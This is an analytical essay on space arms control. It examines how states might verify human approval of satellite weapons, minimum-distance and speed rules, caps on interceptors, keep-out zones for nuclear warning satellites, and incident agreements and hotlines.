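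The objection to inspecting satellites on the ground has always been secrecy. When states wrote the Outer Space Treaty, inspections would have exposed spy satellites, which were on 48 of the 121 rockets launched in the year before the treaty opened for signature. Huber puts the share of launches carrying spy satellites today at about 5%. Inspectors could also measure neutrons through a cover, without seeing the satellite. This would detect nuclear warheads but not conventional projectiles, which emit no telltale radiation and which inspectors could find only by looking inside.

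Gleason considers inspections of launch sites and satellite factories the most optimistic option, because they require the most trust. Inspections would also miss launches from secret sites or submarines, though missile-warning satellites would detect the rocket and other states could demand an explanation.

States can use different methods for different satellites. Huber calculates that checking 67 hard-to-reach satellites another way, such as on the ground, would reduce the number of inspector spacecraft needed from 69 to 58. Many of these satellites fly in orbits whose planes all rotate at the same rate, so an inspector spacecraft cannot drift from one plane to the next and would have to burn a lot of fuel to move between them. For future satellites in such orbits, a check at the launch site is clearly better, but it is no longer possible for satellites already in space. Inspectors could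 have checked Kosmos 2553 for nuclear material in an afternoon before its launch in 2022, but now they would have to send a spacecraft to it.

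## Can anyone verify how much a machine decides?

No sensor outside a satellite can show whether a person or a program chose its last manoeuvre. If a guard satellite turns towards an intruder, an officer may have studied the data and sent a command, or the software may have picked the manoeuvre itself. Either way, the same thrusters fire for the same time and the satellite follows the same path. Intercepting its radio traffic would not settle the question, because satellites routinely exchange encrypted data with the ground and a computer can send commands too.

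How much a machine decides can also change quickly. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, point out that letting a weapon fire without a person's signal could be as simple as flipping a software switch. They consider it virtually impossible to verify that no such option exists. Inspectors would have to read the control software, which armed forces would find far too intrusive. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that the owner could quickly upload a different version after the inspection. Satellites receive updates by radio, so the owner would not need to touch the hardware.

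A rule would also have to define what counts as a human decision. Gubrud and Altmann criticise the Pentagon's definition of "target selection" because it leaves open whether an operator has to pick out a target on a screen or can just say "Go" when the computer presents one. An officer who approves every recommendation within a second is formally in the loop but decides very little.

| Method | What it could prove | How a state could cheat |
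|---|---|---|
| Timing reactions | Nobody approved a response that came too fast | Make the software wait |
| Lock that needs a human key | Software on board cannot release the weapon alone | Connect the key to a computer on the ground |
| Inspecting ground control | Staff and procedures for human approval exist | Change the settings after the visit, or use another control room |
| Demonstrations and joint exercises | The satellite can wait for a person | Switch to another mode afterwards |
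| Sealed record | Nobody altered the log after sealing it | Write a false log, or leave things out |

### Timing the reaction

Some satellite responses are too fast for a person to have approved. For a satellite in geostationary orbit, the signal's round trip and the press of a button together take about half a second, so if the satellite responds to an unexpected event within 0.4 seconds, it did so without approval from the ground.

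A slow response doesn't prove that a person made the decision, because programmers can make the software wait. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method with the same weakness, which checks an exported chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a late reply could come from a nearby chip that waited.

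Waiting often does no harm in orbit, because many threats to satellites leave minutes or hours to respond, whereas on a battlefield it would lose the speed that makes automation attractive. An outside observer would also struggle to tell when a satellite with a weak electric thruster began to respond, because it leaves its old path so slowly.

A gap in contact can be a better clue than reaction speed that software made a decision. If an event and the satellite's reaction to it both occur during the same gap in contact with the ground, the satellite's software selected the reaction. But to confirm the gap, observers would have to know about every ground station and relay the satellite can use, and laser links are hard to detect from outside because their beams are narrow.

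Altmann suggests looking for swarms that split into more independent groups than a plausible number of operators could control. But Starlink's average rate of avoidance manoeuvres would not by itself prove that software makes the decisions, because four people on duty around the clock could spend five minutes on each. A sudden burst of manoeuvres would be stronger evidence. If 400 satellites dodged in different directions within a minute, nobody could have considered each manoeuvre, although one officer might have approved the whole plan.

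### Locks that need a human key

Some nuclear weapons have a permissive action link, a lock that keeps the weapon from working until someone enters the right code. An orbital weapon could have a similar lock in the circuit that releases its projectile. The commander would hold a physical key that produces a code valid for one target and only a few minutes. The satellite's computer could recommend a shot but not produce the code.

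Inspectors who examined the lock before launch could be fairly confident that the software on board could not fire the weapon alone, but they would not know whether a person or a computer was using the key. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a remote automated system could send the signals needed to fire a weapon. The owner would only have to leave the key connected to a computer.

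Even then, the lock would have some value. A weapon that needs a fresh code cannot fire when it is out of contact, so jamming could not trigger an automatic attack. This works only if the lock itself limits how long a code stays valid. Otherwise the owner could send codes months in advance.

Such a lock would be harder to remove in orbit than on the ground. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss chips that could guarantee that a drone needs a human in the loop. They leave open how to stop the owner from swapping the chip for an unrestricted one when war breaks out. Swapping a chip on a satellite would take a repair mission.

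A key lock controls only the weapon it secures, and a satellite can also use its thrusters to ram another. Locking the thrusters too would stop the satellite from dodging by itself. A run-time assurance layer, the program that overrides an unsafe controller, could forbid ramming, but the owner might be able to change that program by radio. Key locks therefore suit interceptors much better than guard satellites that attack by ramming.

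Both sides would also have to trust the lock's design. A rival would look for a hidden way around it, while the owner would worry about a hidden way to disable the weapon. Harack and colleagues write that Pakistan had the second worry when the United States considered sharing nuclear control technology with it. No method available at the time could resolve that worry.

### Visiting the people on the ground

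Inspectors could visit a satellite's control centre to count the operators, read the procedures, see who holds the keys and watch how a request for approval reaches an officer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls physical inspection the most straightforward way to check AI hardware and rates it as usable today, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that greater access to data centres can often make up for missing verification technology. With satellites, inspectors can get that access only to the ground part of the system, because they can't visit a satellite in orbit.

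*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that an inspection system designed around declared nuclear facilities repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. A control room would be much easier to hide than a nuclear plant, because it needs only some computers and a link to an antenna.

Staff may reveal violations that inspectors miss on a visit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification for large-scale AI computing. Three of these are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, which don't require access to the hardware and so could also work for satellites. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If automatic firing is just a setting,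 very few people need to know it has been switched on.

Developing an automatic mode takes more people. Gubrud and Altmann expect militarily useful autonomous weapons to need extensive testing, which would be difficult to conceal. This helps verification less in orbit, because a test of an automatic approach looks the same as a test of a piloted one.

In a joint exercise, a rival's officers could sit in the control room while a satellite approached a target the officers controlled. They could change the target's course without warning and see whether the satellite waited for permission. This would prove that the satellite can wait, but its owner could switch it to another mode the next day. Altmann wants states to accept foreign observers at military manoeuvres, as European states already do under an agreement called the Vienna Document. Armed forces might object that a possible attacker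 could learn from an exercise how long their approval takes.

### A sealed record, step by step

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking who controlled an attack after it has happened, since nobody can verify beforehand what a weapon's software will do. The weapon's owner would keep a detailed record of each attack, and an international treaty organisation would hold a cryptographic hash of that record. A hash is a short string, typically 32 bytes, computed from a file of any length. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the string, and finding a second file with the same string is practically impossible.

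Applied to an armed guard satellite, with the fingerprint going directly to the other side, the method would work like this:

1. At 12:00:00 the satellite logs its sensor data, which show an intruder 40 km away and approaching at 100 metres per second.
2. At 12:00:05 the software classifies the intruder as hostile and recommends firing. It adds the recommendation to the log.
3. At 12:01:10 an officer approves the shot with a physical key. The control centre logs the approval, the officer's identity and what was on the officer's screen.
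4. At 12:01:12 the satellite fires and logs the time.
5. Within seconds, the control centre calculates the fingerprint of the complete log and sends it to the other side, which notes when it arrived.
6. Six months later, an inquiry asks for the log. The other side calculates the fingerprint of the file it receives and compares it with the one it already holds.

The fingerprint is

$$f=H(L\,\Vert\,r)$$

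where *H* is the hash function, *L* is the log and *r* is a long random number added to the end of the log. The owner reveals *r* only when it opens the log. Without this number, the other side could guess what the log might contain and test each guess against the fingerprint.

If the fingerprints match, the log has not changed since 12:01. The owner cannot have added an approval during the six months in between.

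Gubrud and Altmann would also record a video of the operator's hands on the controls. They would store the fingerprints in "glass boxes", recorders with a public design, one at the control station and one on the weapon. The station's time stamp must be earlier than the weapon's, because otherwise the operator's command cannot have caused the shot. A projectile that destroys itself on impact would send its data to the control station first. The treaty organisation would normally collect the fingerprints during inspections, but Altmann also allows for a secure data link, which is the only practical option for a satellite.

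### Why a matching record can still be false

A match does not prove that the log was true when it was recorded. The owner's software could have written the officer's approval itself, using a key connected to a computer, and radar cannot show who approved the shot. The owner could also invent the sensor data, but the other side can compare them with its own radar tracks. If the log puts an intruder 5 km away when radar showed it at 50 km, the other side can tell that the log is false.

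The log may also be incomplete. The owner could leave out a second computer that made the real decision, or fail to record an attack at all. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to address this problem in AI data centres, using devices that fingerprint all data entering or leaving. The design does not need a processor that both sides trust, but it assumes that someone physically monitors the site so no data can bypass the devices. Nobody can guard a satellite like this, and it could take commands from any suitable antenna in view.

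Cankaya and colleagues also calculate that if an operator misreports one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record. Such sampling helps with a data centre that produces millions of records, but a state might use a weapon in orbit once in a decade, and investigators would need to know whether the record of that use was true.

Sending fingerprints on a fixed schedule would make it harder to leave out records. If a satellite sent one every minute, whether or not anything had happened, its owner could not later claim that no record existed for the minute of an attack. The timing of the fingerprints would also not reveal when something important had happened. At that rate, a constellation of 400 satellites would send only about 18 megabytes of fingerprints a day.

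The schedule fails if a satellite loses contact, which is also when its software is most likely to act alone. The satellite cannot send a fingerprint until the link returns, and its software could rewrite the log in the meantime. An owner could also blame a missing fingerprint on jamming.

A log that nobody has tampered with can also fail the check. If one of the silent radiation errors that Wang describes corrupts a log after the control centre has calculated its fingerprint, the log will no longer match the fingerprint and the owner will appear to have tampered with it. Keeping several copies would help, as would fingerprinting the log in small pieces so that one error affects only one piece.

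The owner might refuse to open the log, claiming that it contains military secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, proposes a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. A program there could check the log against its fingerprint and answer only agreed questions, such as whether the approval came before the shot. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated checks in which each party's data stayed private. Harack doubts that current commercial technology could withstand a determined attack by a great power. If engineers solve that problem, the method would suit satellites well because the check takes place on the ground.

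Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically and that nobody knows whether states would release their records.

### Records for a state's own commanders

The article in The Space Review about a satellite with only seconds to respond calls for an "authority architecture", a set of rules for what military satellites may decide by themselves. US Space Force doctrine would define the thresholds beyond which a satellite may act alone and assign responsibility for its mistakes. Engineers would build limits into the hardware from the start. A satellite that had lost contact would record each decision in a tamper-proof log, and its own chain of command would review the log once contact returned.

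This would not reassure China or Russia, because only US commanders would see the log. But a force that already keeps such records could make them useful to an outside inquiry by sending fingerprints of them to another state, which would take little extra work compared with building the logging system. The article's proposal therefore makes sense as a first step even without a treaty.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar system for AI agents in general. Owners would register each agent under a legally responsible person, and software would check each action against the applicable rules as it happened. The paper notes that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. A satellite's key has the same limitation. If a named officer were responsible for every shot the satellite took,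 including automatic ones, an inquiry could establish who must answer for a shot without having to prove who fired it.

### Should states regulate only the effects?

Sceptics conclude that a treaty should leave autonomy out. Altmann quotes a US commission on AI that called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but also recommended looking for ways to verify it. Nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements, such as using neutron detectors to tell types of missile apart under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent measurement.

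Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They expect rules for data centres to become verifiable in that time. One method they consider is proving that a weapon lacks the computing power to act alone. That would hardly work for satellites, which can already carry processors fast enough for the US Air Force's experimental controllers.

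Sceptics would instead limit what satellites do, such as how close they come to others or whether they create debris. Radars can check this, and a collision does the same damage whether a person or a machine ordered it. A rule that nobody can check also puts states that obey it at a disadvantage. But limits on what satellites do are little help in preventing mistakes. A state may intend to obey a ban on destroying satellites and still break it because its software misread another satellite's approach.

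A rule on human control can reduce that risk even if no rival can verify it, because it governs what a state's own forces build. Gubrud and Altmann's version would require a person to decide on each use of force, except for some defences that protect people from incoming missiles when there is no time for a human decision. Golden Dome's interceptors might qualify for this exemption, but an armed satellite guarding an uncrewed one would not. Engineers would have to design the guard satellite to wait for approval, and an officer could refuse to switch on an automatic mode. Some governments already give their forces such instructions through national policies on human control.

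Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect some bans that have no verification measures, such as those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. The comparison is only partly convincing, because blinding lasers leave injured soldiers as evidence, while an automatic decision may leave no trace outside the owner's computers. Automatic firing could also give a bigger military advantage than either of those weapons, especially in missile defence.

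Self-interest is a better reason to expect compliance, because a government does not want its own satellite to start a war by mistake. Aarne and Petrie note that technical guarantees could also help a state keep control of its own AI-based forces. States could begin keeping sealed records voluntarily for this purpose, and the requirements could become stricter later. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced weaker ones.

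Governments have their own reasons to keep a human in control of firing, but those reasons weaken in a crisis, when a government may decide that waiting for human approval is more dangerous than risking a mistake. Its rivals know this and could not see from outside whether it had removed the approval step, so they would have to plan for satellites that fire by themselves.

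## Which limits could be agreed and checked?

Rivals could most easily check a ban on tests that leave debris in orbit and a rule on close approaches, because radars can detect most breaches of either. Neither would reduce the number of weapons in orbit. A cap on interceptors would, but it is harder to check and would require the United States to give up much of Golden Dome.

These limits don't need perfect verification, but rivals do need to notice a breach before the cheating country has gained much from it. A limit that is hard to check can therefore still be useful if a country would gain little by breaking it.

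| Limit | What counts as a breach | Who could see it | Who gives up most | How fast cheating pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on debris-creating tests, from the ground or from orbit | Deliberately breaking up an object so that pieces stay in orbit | Anyone with good radar, including companies | China, Russia and India | Slowly, because one test adds confidence but no weapons |
| Minimum distance, speed limit and notice | Coming too close, or closing too fast, without notice | States and companies that track satellites | Russia and the United States, which both approach foreign satellites | Minutes to hours |
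| Human approval for destroying a satellite | Software attacks a target that no person has approved | Nobody outside the owner's forces | Whoever has the most automated defences, probably the United States | At once, but the gain is small unless there are many targets |
| Cap on interceptors | Too many interceptors, or interceptors that orbit too high | Altitude: anyone with radar. Number: only those who can recognise an interceptor | United States | Months for missile defence; about a day against satellites, even within the cap |
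| Protection for nuclear warning satellites | Entering a protected zone without notice, or jamming or blinding the satellite | The owner, though it may not know who is jamming | China and Russia | Hours for an approach; at once for jamming |
| Incidents agreement with a hotline | Mock attacks, missing notices, unanswered calls | Both sides | Nobody gives up much | Cheating gains little |

### Tests that leave debris

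The existing pledge against destructive tests covers only missiles launched from Earth. An extended ban would also cover deliberate ramming and projectiles fired from satellites. Even this ban would probably not have covered China's October 2026 test, since trackers found no new fragments.

Radars would soon detect a satellite's breakup, but it might be hard to prove that it was deliberate. Missile-warning satellites would detect a launch from the ground, but a state that destroyed its own satellite with a weapon already in orbit could blame an exploding battery. Other states would then have only the tracks of nearby satellites as evidence.

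A simpler rule came up in the US-Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, according to Gleason. It would forbid any country's satellite from touching another country's satellite or changing the other satellite's orbit. The rule needs no definition of a weapon, and tracking would reveal a changed orbit. It would not stop a state from testing weapons on its own satellites, so it would supplement a test ban rather than replace one.

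The Space Review's *The case for a kinetic anti-satellite test ban* proposes a narrower limit, a treaty between the United States and China banning high-altitude tests of direct-ascent missiles. Of the four tests since 2000, only the Chinese test of 2007 left debris that will last for centuries, so a ban on high-altitude tests would prevent the worst damage. The article says critics will probably call this too limited.

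A state would gain little by breaking a ban on destructive anti-satellite tests, because it can learn nearly as much by steering a weapon close past a target. The ban therefore protects the orbit much more than it limits weapons. *Orbital Battlefields* (von Suesskind, 2025) proposes a Space Preservation Fund as part of a plan that includes tracking and removing debris. Removal might work for a few large objects, but it could not replace the ban, because no spacecraft could collect the tens of thousands of small fragments from even one broken satellite.

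### How much warning does a minimum distance give?

States do not agree on what a threatening approach looks like. In 2024 Brigadier General Anthony Mastalir of the US Space Force asked whether all nations have "a shared understanding" of hostile intent in space, Defense One reported. Jessica West of Project Ploughshares told Canadian parliamentarians that there is not even a tacit agreement on safe distances, according to openparliament.ca. She suggested that states give notice before inspecting another satellite.

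A minimum distance sounds like the obvious rule, but the warning it gives depends on speed. If a satellite crosses the limit at distance *d* and closes at speed *v*, it arrives after

$$t=\frac{d}{v}$$

A satellite that crosses a 50 km limit at a closing speed of 10 m/s would take 5,000 seconds, or 83 minutes, to reach the other satellite. In that time, an officer could study the data, call the other operator and order an evasive maneuver. At 100 m/s, the satellite would take 500 seconds, or about 8 minutes, barely enough time to approve a response the crew has already prepared.

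The rule must therefore also limit speed. The closing speed must stay below the distance *d* divided by 3,600 seconds to guarantee an hour's warning. That allows about 14 m/s at 50 km but only 1.4 m/s at 5 km, so a satellite has to slow down as it approaches. Programmers could write this limit into a satellite's safety layer.

An attacker could obey the approach speed limit and then suddenly accelerate. A satellite 5 km from its target that added 100 m/s would arrive in about 50 seconds. Negotiators would have to base the minimum distance on how much speed a satellite could suddenly add, and the speed limit on how much warning they want in ordinary cases.

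Kosmos 2612 approached ICEYE-X36 slowly in October 2026, going from more than 320 km away to about 5 km in a day, an average of less than 4 m/s. At that speed, a 50 km limit would have given ICEYE more than three hours' warning. Kosmos 2612 would have stayed within the speed limit and broken the rule only by coming close without notice.

### Why the rule is hard to apply in low orbits

Suppose 5,000 satellites fly in a layer 20 km thick at an altitude of 550 km, on orbits that cross in all directions. Each satellite would pass within 50 km of another about 700 times a day, or once every two minutes. Most passes would last about ten seconds and be harmless. If a rule against approaching within 50 km counted these passes, every operator would break it repeatedly every day. A satellite attacked head-on would also have only about three seconds' warning after the attacker crossed the 50 km limit.

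In *Why There Should Not Be a Norm for “Minimum Safe Distance” Between Satellites*, Dickey and Wilson (2023) point out that a satellite on the far side of the Earth can be a more immediate danger than one a few kilometres away. The Iridium satellite and the dead Russian satellite that collided in 2009 were continents apart minutes earlier. Dickey and Wilson want operators to compare their data, methods and risk thresholds instead of setting a minimum distance.

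A limit on collision risk is the right approach to fast crossings, but it does not deal with a satellite that stays close to another. If the owner controls the satellite precisely, the probability of a collision stays close to zero, so an alarm based on that probability would not go off. Low orbits probably also need limits on distance and speed for satellites that have nearly matched each other's orbits.

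Relative speed could separate the two cases. Two satellites at an altitude of 550 km can meet at less than 500 m/s only if their orbital planes differ by less than about four degrees. Some satellites with no hostile purpose would still trigger the rule, perhaps including the Russian one that passed ICEYE-X36 in May 2026.

### Human approval for destroying a satellite

A rule that a person must approve every attack that destroys a satellite would be the hardest to check. Outsiders cannot see whether a person or software made the decision, and a state could break the rule with a software update.

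A software update that removed human approval would help little against a slow approach, which leaves time for a human decision. Cheating would help most in a surprise attack on hundreds of satellites, where software could assign targets and fire faster than officers could review the targets. The rule should therefore require approval for each target, not just for the operation as a whole.

The United States would probably want an exemption for missile defence. Since an interceptor built to hit missiles can also hit satellites, the exemption would have to depend on the target, not the weapon. Software could then fire at a missile without approval but never at an object in a stable orbit.

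### Capping interceptors

A cap on space-based interceptors would restrict missile defence far more than attacks on satellites. Keeping one interceptor in range of a missile launch takes about 800 in orbit, and Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Missing the Mark* (2026) cites estimates as high as 1,600 for every incoming missile. If a state were limited to 100, Russia and China could therefore be confident that their missiles would get through. But 100 interceptors would still threaten many satellites, so a cap that protected satellites would have to be close to zero.

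The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each side 100 interceptors at each of two sites, later reduced to one site. These sites were on the ground, where satellites could watch them. The treaty banned interceptors in orbit rather than limiting their number.

A ban is also harder to break quickly than a cap. Under a cap, a state may test its interceptors and keep a factory running. In the 1980s, it would still have struggled to launch them. FPRI notes that Brilliant Pebbles' launch requirements were extremely demanding for the time. Rockets now fly far more often. If each rocket carried 20 interceptors and three flew every week, a state with enough interceptors in storage could go from 100 in orbit to 800 in about 12 weeks. Rivals would see the launches but might mistake the interceptors for communications satellites.

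The Carnegie Endowment's *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), by James Acton, Thomas MacDonald and Pranay Vaddi, proposes that the United States, Russia and China ban testing and deploying space-based anti-missile weapons. Sensors that track missiles would remain legal. Each state would use its own satellites and radars to look for tests. A state might hide some tests, but it would need many before it could rely on the weapon. The Shiyan-33 case partly supports this approach, since US officials say they noticed the test, but the projectile's target is still publicly uncertain.

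An altitude limit would be much easier to check than a numerical limit. A ceiling of 600 km would barely constrain missile defence, because its interceptors have to fly low anyway, and most debris from accidents below the ceiling would come down within decades. But the ceiling would not protect satellites above it. An interceptor that can change its velocity by 4 km/s could climb from 500 km to the Space Development Agency's satellites at 1,000 km in about two and a half minutes.

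A state that broke a cap could also gain more than missile defence. *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) examines whether one state could deny its rivals access to space, including with interceptors. Launches are an obvious target because shooting down rising rockets could stop an enemy from replacing lost satellites.

The United States would give up most under either a cap or a ban, and would want something in return. The Carnegie report suggests that China stop producing nuclear material for weapons in exchange for a US promise not to test or deploy missile defences in space. It argues that the United States would give up little by making this promise, because it would probably never deploy a useful system. The report predates Golden Dome and the Chinese test, and both governments may now value these weapons more. According to the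 Congressional Research Service, the Soviet Union also tried to limit US defences in space during the talks that led to the START I treaty of 1991, but the treaty did not include such limits.

Congress could slow the programme without any foreign agreement. A Senate amendment published by the Office of Senator Markey (2025) would have limited money for designing and developing interceptors. Its conditions included an independent review by the National Academy of Sciences and a commitment to realistic testing before deployment. Rivals would not need to verify such a limit, but a later Congress could reverse it and it would not restrain China.

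### Protecting nuclear warning satellites

In *Nuclear Command-and-Control Satellites Should Be Off Limits* (Defense One, 2021), Acton and MacDonald propose that the United States, Russia and China keep their spacecraft at least 430 miles (about 700 km) from one another's high-altitude satellites. A state that needed to move a satellite through one of these keep-out zones would give at least 24 hours' notice. The Carnegie report adds that the zones would apply only to satellites that a state had declared.

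At these distances, a satellite's owner would have hours of warning. Another satellite drifting along the geostationary ring by one degree of longitude a day moves at about 8.5 m/s and would take 23 hours to cross 700 km. At 100 m/s it would take about two hours. Acton and MacDonald accept that a keep-out zone cannot stop an attack, but it gives the owner time to evade one. It also makes innocent moves less alarming in a war, because a state that did not want to attack warning satellites would have good reason to stay out of the zone.

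A zone with a radius of 700 km would be 1,400 km across and cover nearly 19 geostationary slots, which are each about 75 km wide. Dickey and Wilson raise this objection but count only about ten slots, because they treat 700 km as the zone's full width. The zone would also include the graveyard orbits 300 to 500 km higher, where operators leave old satellites.

However, the zones would bind only three states, so other countries could still use the whole ring. If each of the three declared ten satellites, the 30 zones would cover about 16% of the ring. Negotiators could also make the zones flatter so that they did not reach the graveyard orbits.

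According to the Carnegie report, resistance would probably come mainly from China and Russia, which appear to want the ability to threaten US satellites in high orbits. Both are also investing in their own high-altitude military satellites, which gives them something to protect. The United States would have to give up unannounced inspections of any satellite the others declared.

A zone does not protect satellites from jamming, lasers or hacking, so the states would also have to promise not to interfere with the declared satellites. New START contained a similar promise about the satellites used to check compliance with it.

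The zones will become less useful as warning satellites move to low orbit. SpaceNews reports that an Atlantic Council study recommends hardening the low-orbit satellites that support US nuclear command against radiation. States could list protected satellites there and promise not to attack them, but they could not keep everyone else 700 km away.

### What the Incidents at Sea Agreement did

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that some collided. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required captains to follow the international collision rules, keep clear of the other side's formations and signal their intentions. Captains could not stage mock attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Each side also had to give notice of activities that endangered shipping, normally three to five days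 ahead.

The agreement set no minimum distance. Dickey and Wilson note that US negotiators specifically rejected one and concentrated on unsafe or unprofessional behaviour.

The agreement lasted partly because neither navy had to give up a ship or a weapon, and both wanted to avoid losing sailors in an accident. Captains could also see and photograph a breach themselves. Naval officers discussed complaints at a yearly meeting, largely out of public view, and the meetings continued through the Soviet war in Afghanistan. The agreement did not settle political disputes. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about rights of passage there.

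The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2021) recommends Cold War diplomacy of this kind as a model for space. An article in The Space Review discusses an "Incidents in Space Agreement" but questions whether the idea still has merit now that close approaches and dual-use technology are more common. Dickey (2023) finds that many maritime collision rules do not transfer well to orbit, but that some are useful, including those on poor visibility, communication and what to do when other safeguards fail.

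The comparison fails in several ways. A ship can stop or turn away within minutes, while a satellite cannot stop and may have little fuel for turning. Sailors can see a gun pointing at them, but a jammer or laser may give no sign before it is used. The two navies already shared collision rules, which satellite operators lack. A captain can explain a dangerous turn at the yearly meeting, but officers could explain a manoeuvre chosen by software only if they had good records and permission to discuss them.

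Advance notices are easier to copy. The Carnegie report proposes that the three powers announce space launches, missile tests and missile-defence tests at least 24 hours ahead. In 1995 Russia mistook a research rocket launched off Norway for a US nuclear missile, and the warning reached President Boris Yeltsin within four minutes. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The proposal would need to be extended to interceptors launched from satellites, because it covers only those launched from air, land or sea.

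### Would anyone answer a hotline?

In 2015 OODA Loop relayed a report that the United States and China had set up a direct link to discuss "potential collisions, approaches, or tests" in space. Yet in 2021 China took its complaint about Starlink to the United Nations, and in 2024 Defense One described a hotline for space operations as a new channel.

In 2025, a Council on Foreign Relations report renewed the idea of a space hotline between the United States and China. Nina Armagno, a retired Space Force general who helped lead the work, said it could resemble the US link with Russia, according to Space.com's *US and China need a space hotline for orbital emergencies, experts say*. In the Global Times, the Chinese military expert Zhang Junshe questioned the motives behind the proposal. Military talks in 2025, including a maritime meeting in Shanghai, did not produce a reliable crisis link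 either, according to a Politico report quoted by The Watch. SIPRI's *Seeking Stability in Outer Space* (2026) suggests talks between China and Britain, which might be easier to start but would leave out the satellites that worry China most.

Armagno said a hotline would let each side "pick up the phone and get the truth", but the caller would get only the other side's account and would have to compare it with tracking data. If the satellites are automated, the officer who answers may not know why one moved. A useful hotline therefore needs someone on duty who can read the satellite's logs and order it to back off. Calling also takes time, and eight minutes' warning may not be enough, although 83 minutes would be.

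### Deterrence or a full ban?

Supporters of deterrence think the threat of retaliation protects satellites better than any of these agreements. O'Meara (2026), in *The U.S. Has Weapons in Space. Now What?*, sees deterrence as the main reason for the US disclosure in September and notes that even limited openness might make orbit more stable. Deterrence needs no inspections and does not depend on a rival keeping its word. According to Gleason, the United States first raised concerns in 2013 about Russian compliance with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but did not withdraw until 2019. An interceptor in low orbit would last less than those six years.

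Guard spacecraft are another way to discourage attacks. *Astroscale proposes fleet of 'bodyguard' spacecraft to protect satellites from orbital attacks* (Pultarova, 2026) describes a company's plan to adapt debris-removal and satellite-repair technology for this purpose. A guard might make an attack less likely to succeed, but rivals may see it as a weapon because it can also approach and grab other objects.

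The best reply to the deterrence camp is that threats do not prevent accidents, because a government believes it is under attack when it or its software misreads another satellite's approach. Threats also work poorly against small provocations. In *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor*, Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) cite the approach to ICEYE-X36 as evidence that it is hard to deter an opponent that can shadow satellites cheaply. They want the United States to prepare for a long war by building an industry that can keep launching satellites. That could discourage an attack without putting more weapons in orbit.

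Others want no weapons in orbit at all. Two days after the US disclosure, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was still time for a binding treaty against offensive weapons in space and urged the United States to drop its scepticism, according to Reuters' *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026). An advantage of a ban over a cap is that a single confirmed weapon or test is a breach, so nobody has to count weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's ban on interceptors in orbit lasted 30 years.

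The strongest objection is that a weapon is hard to define, as The Space Review illustrates with the US Mitex inspection satellites. The word "offensive" makes this worse, since every government calls its own weapons defensive. The US disclosure adds another difficulty, because a ban would now have to begin by removing weapons whose type and number are secret, and Russia and China could not confirm that every jammer was gone. A ban on missile interceptors alone would be easier to check, because a state could hardly rely on interceptors it had never tested.
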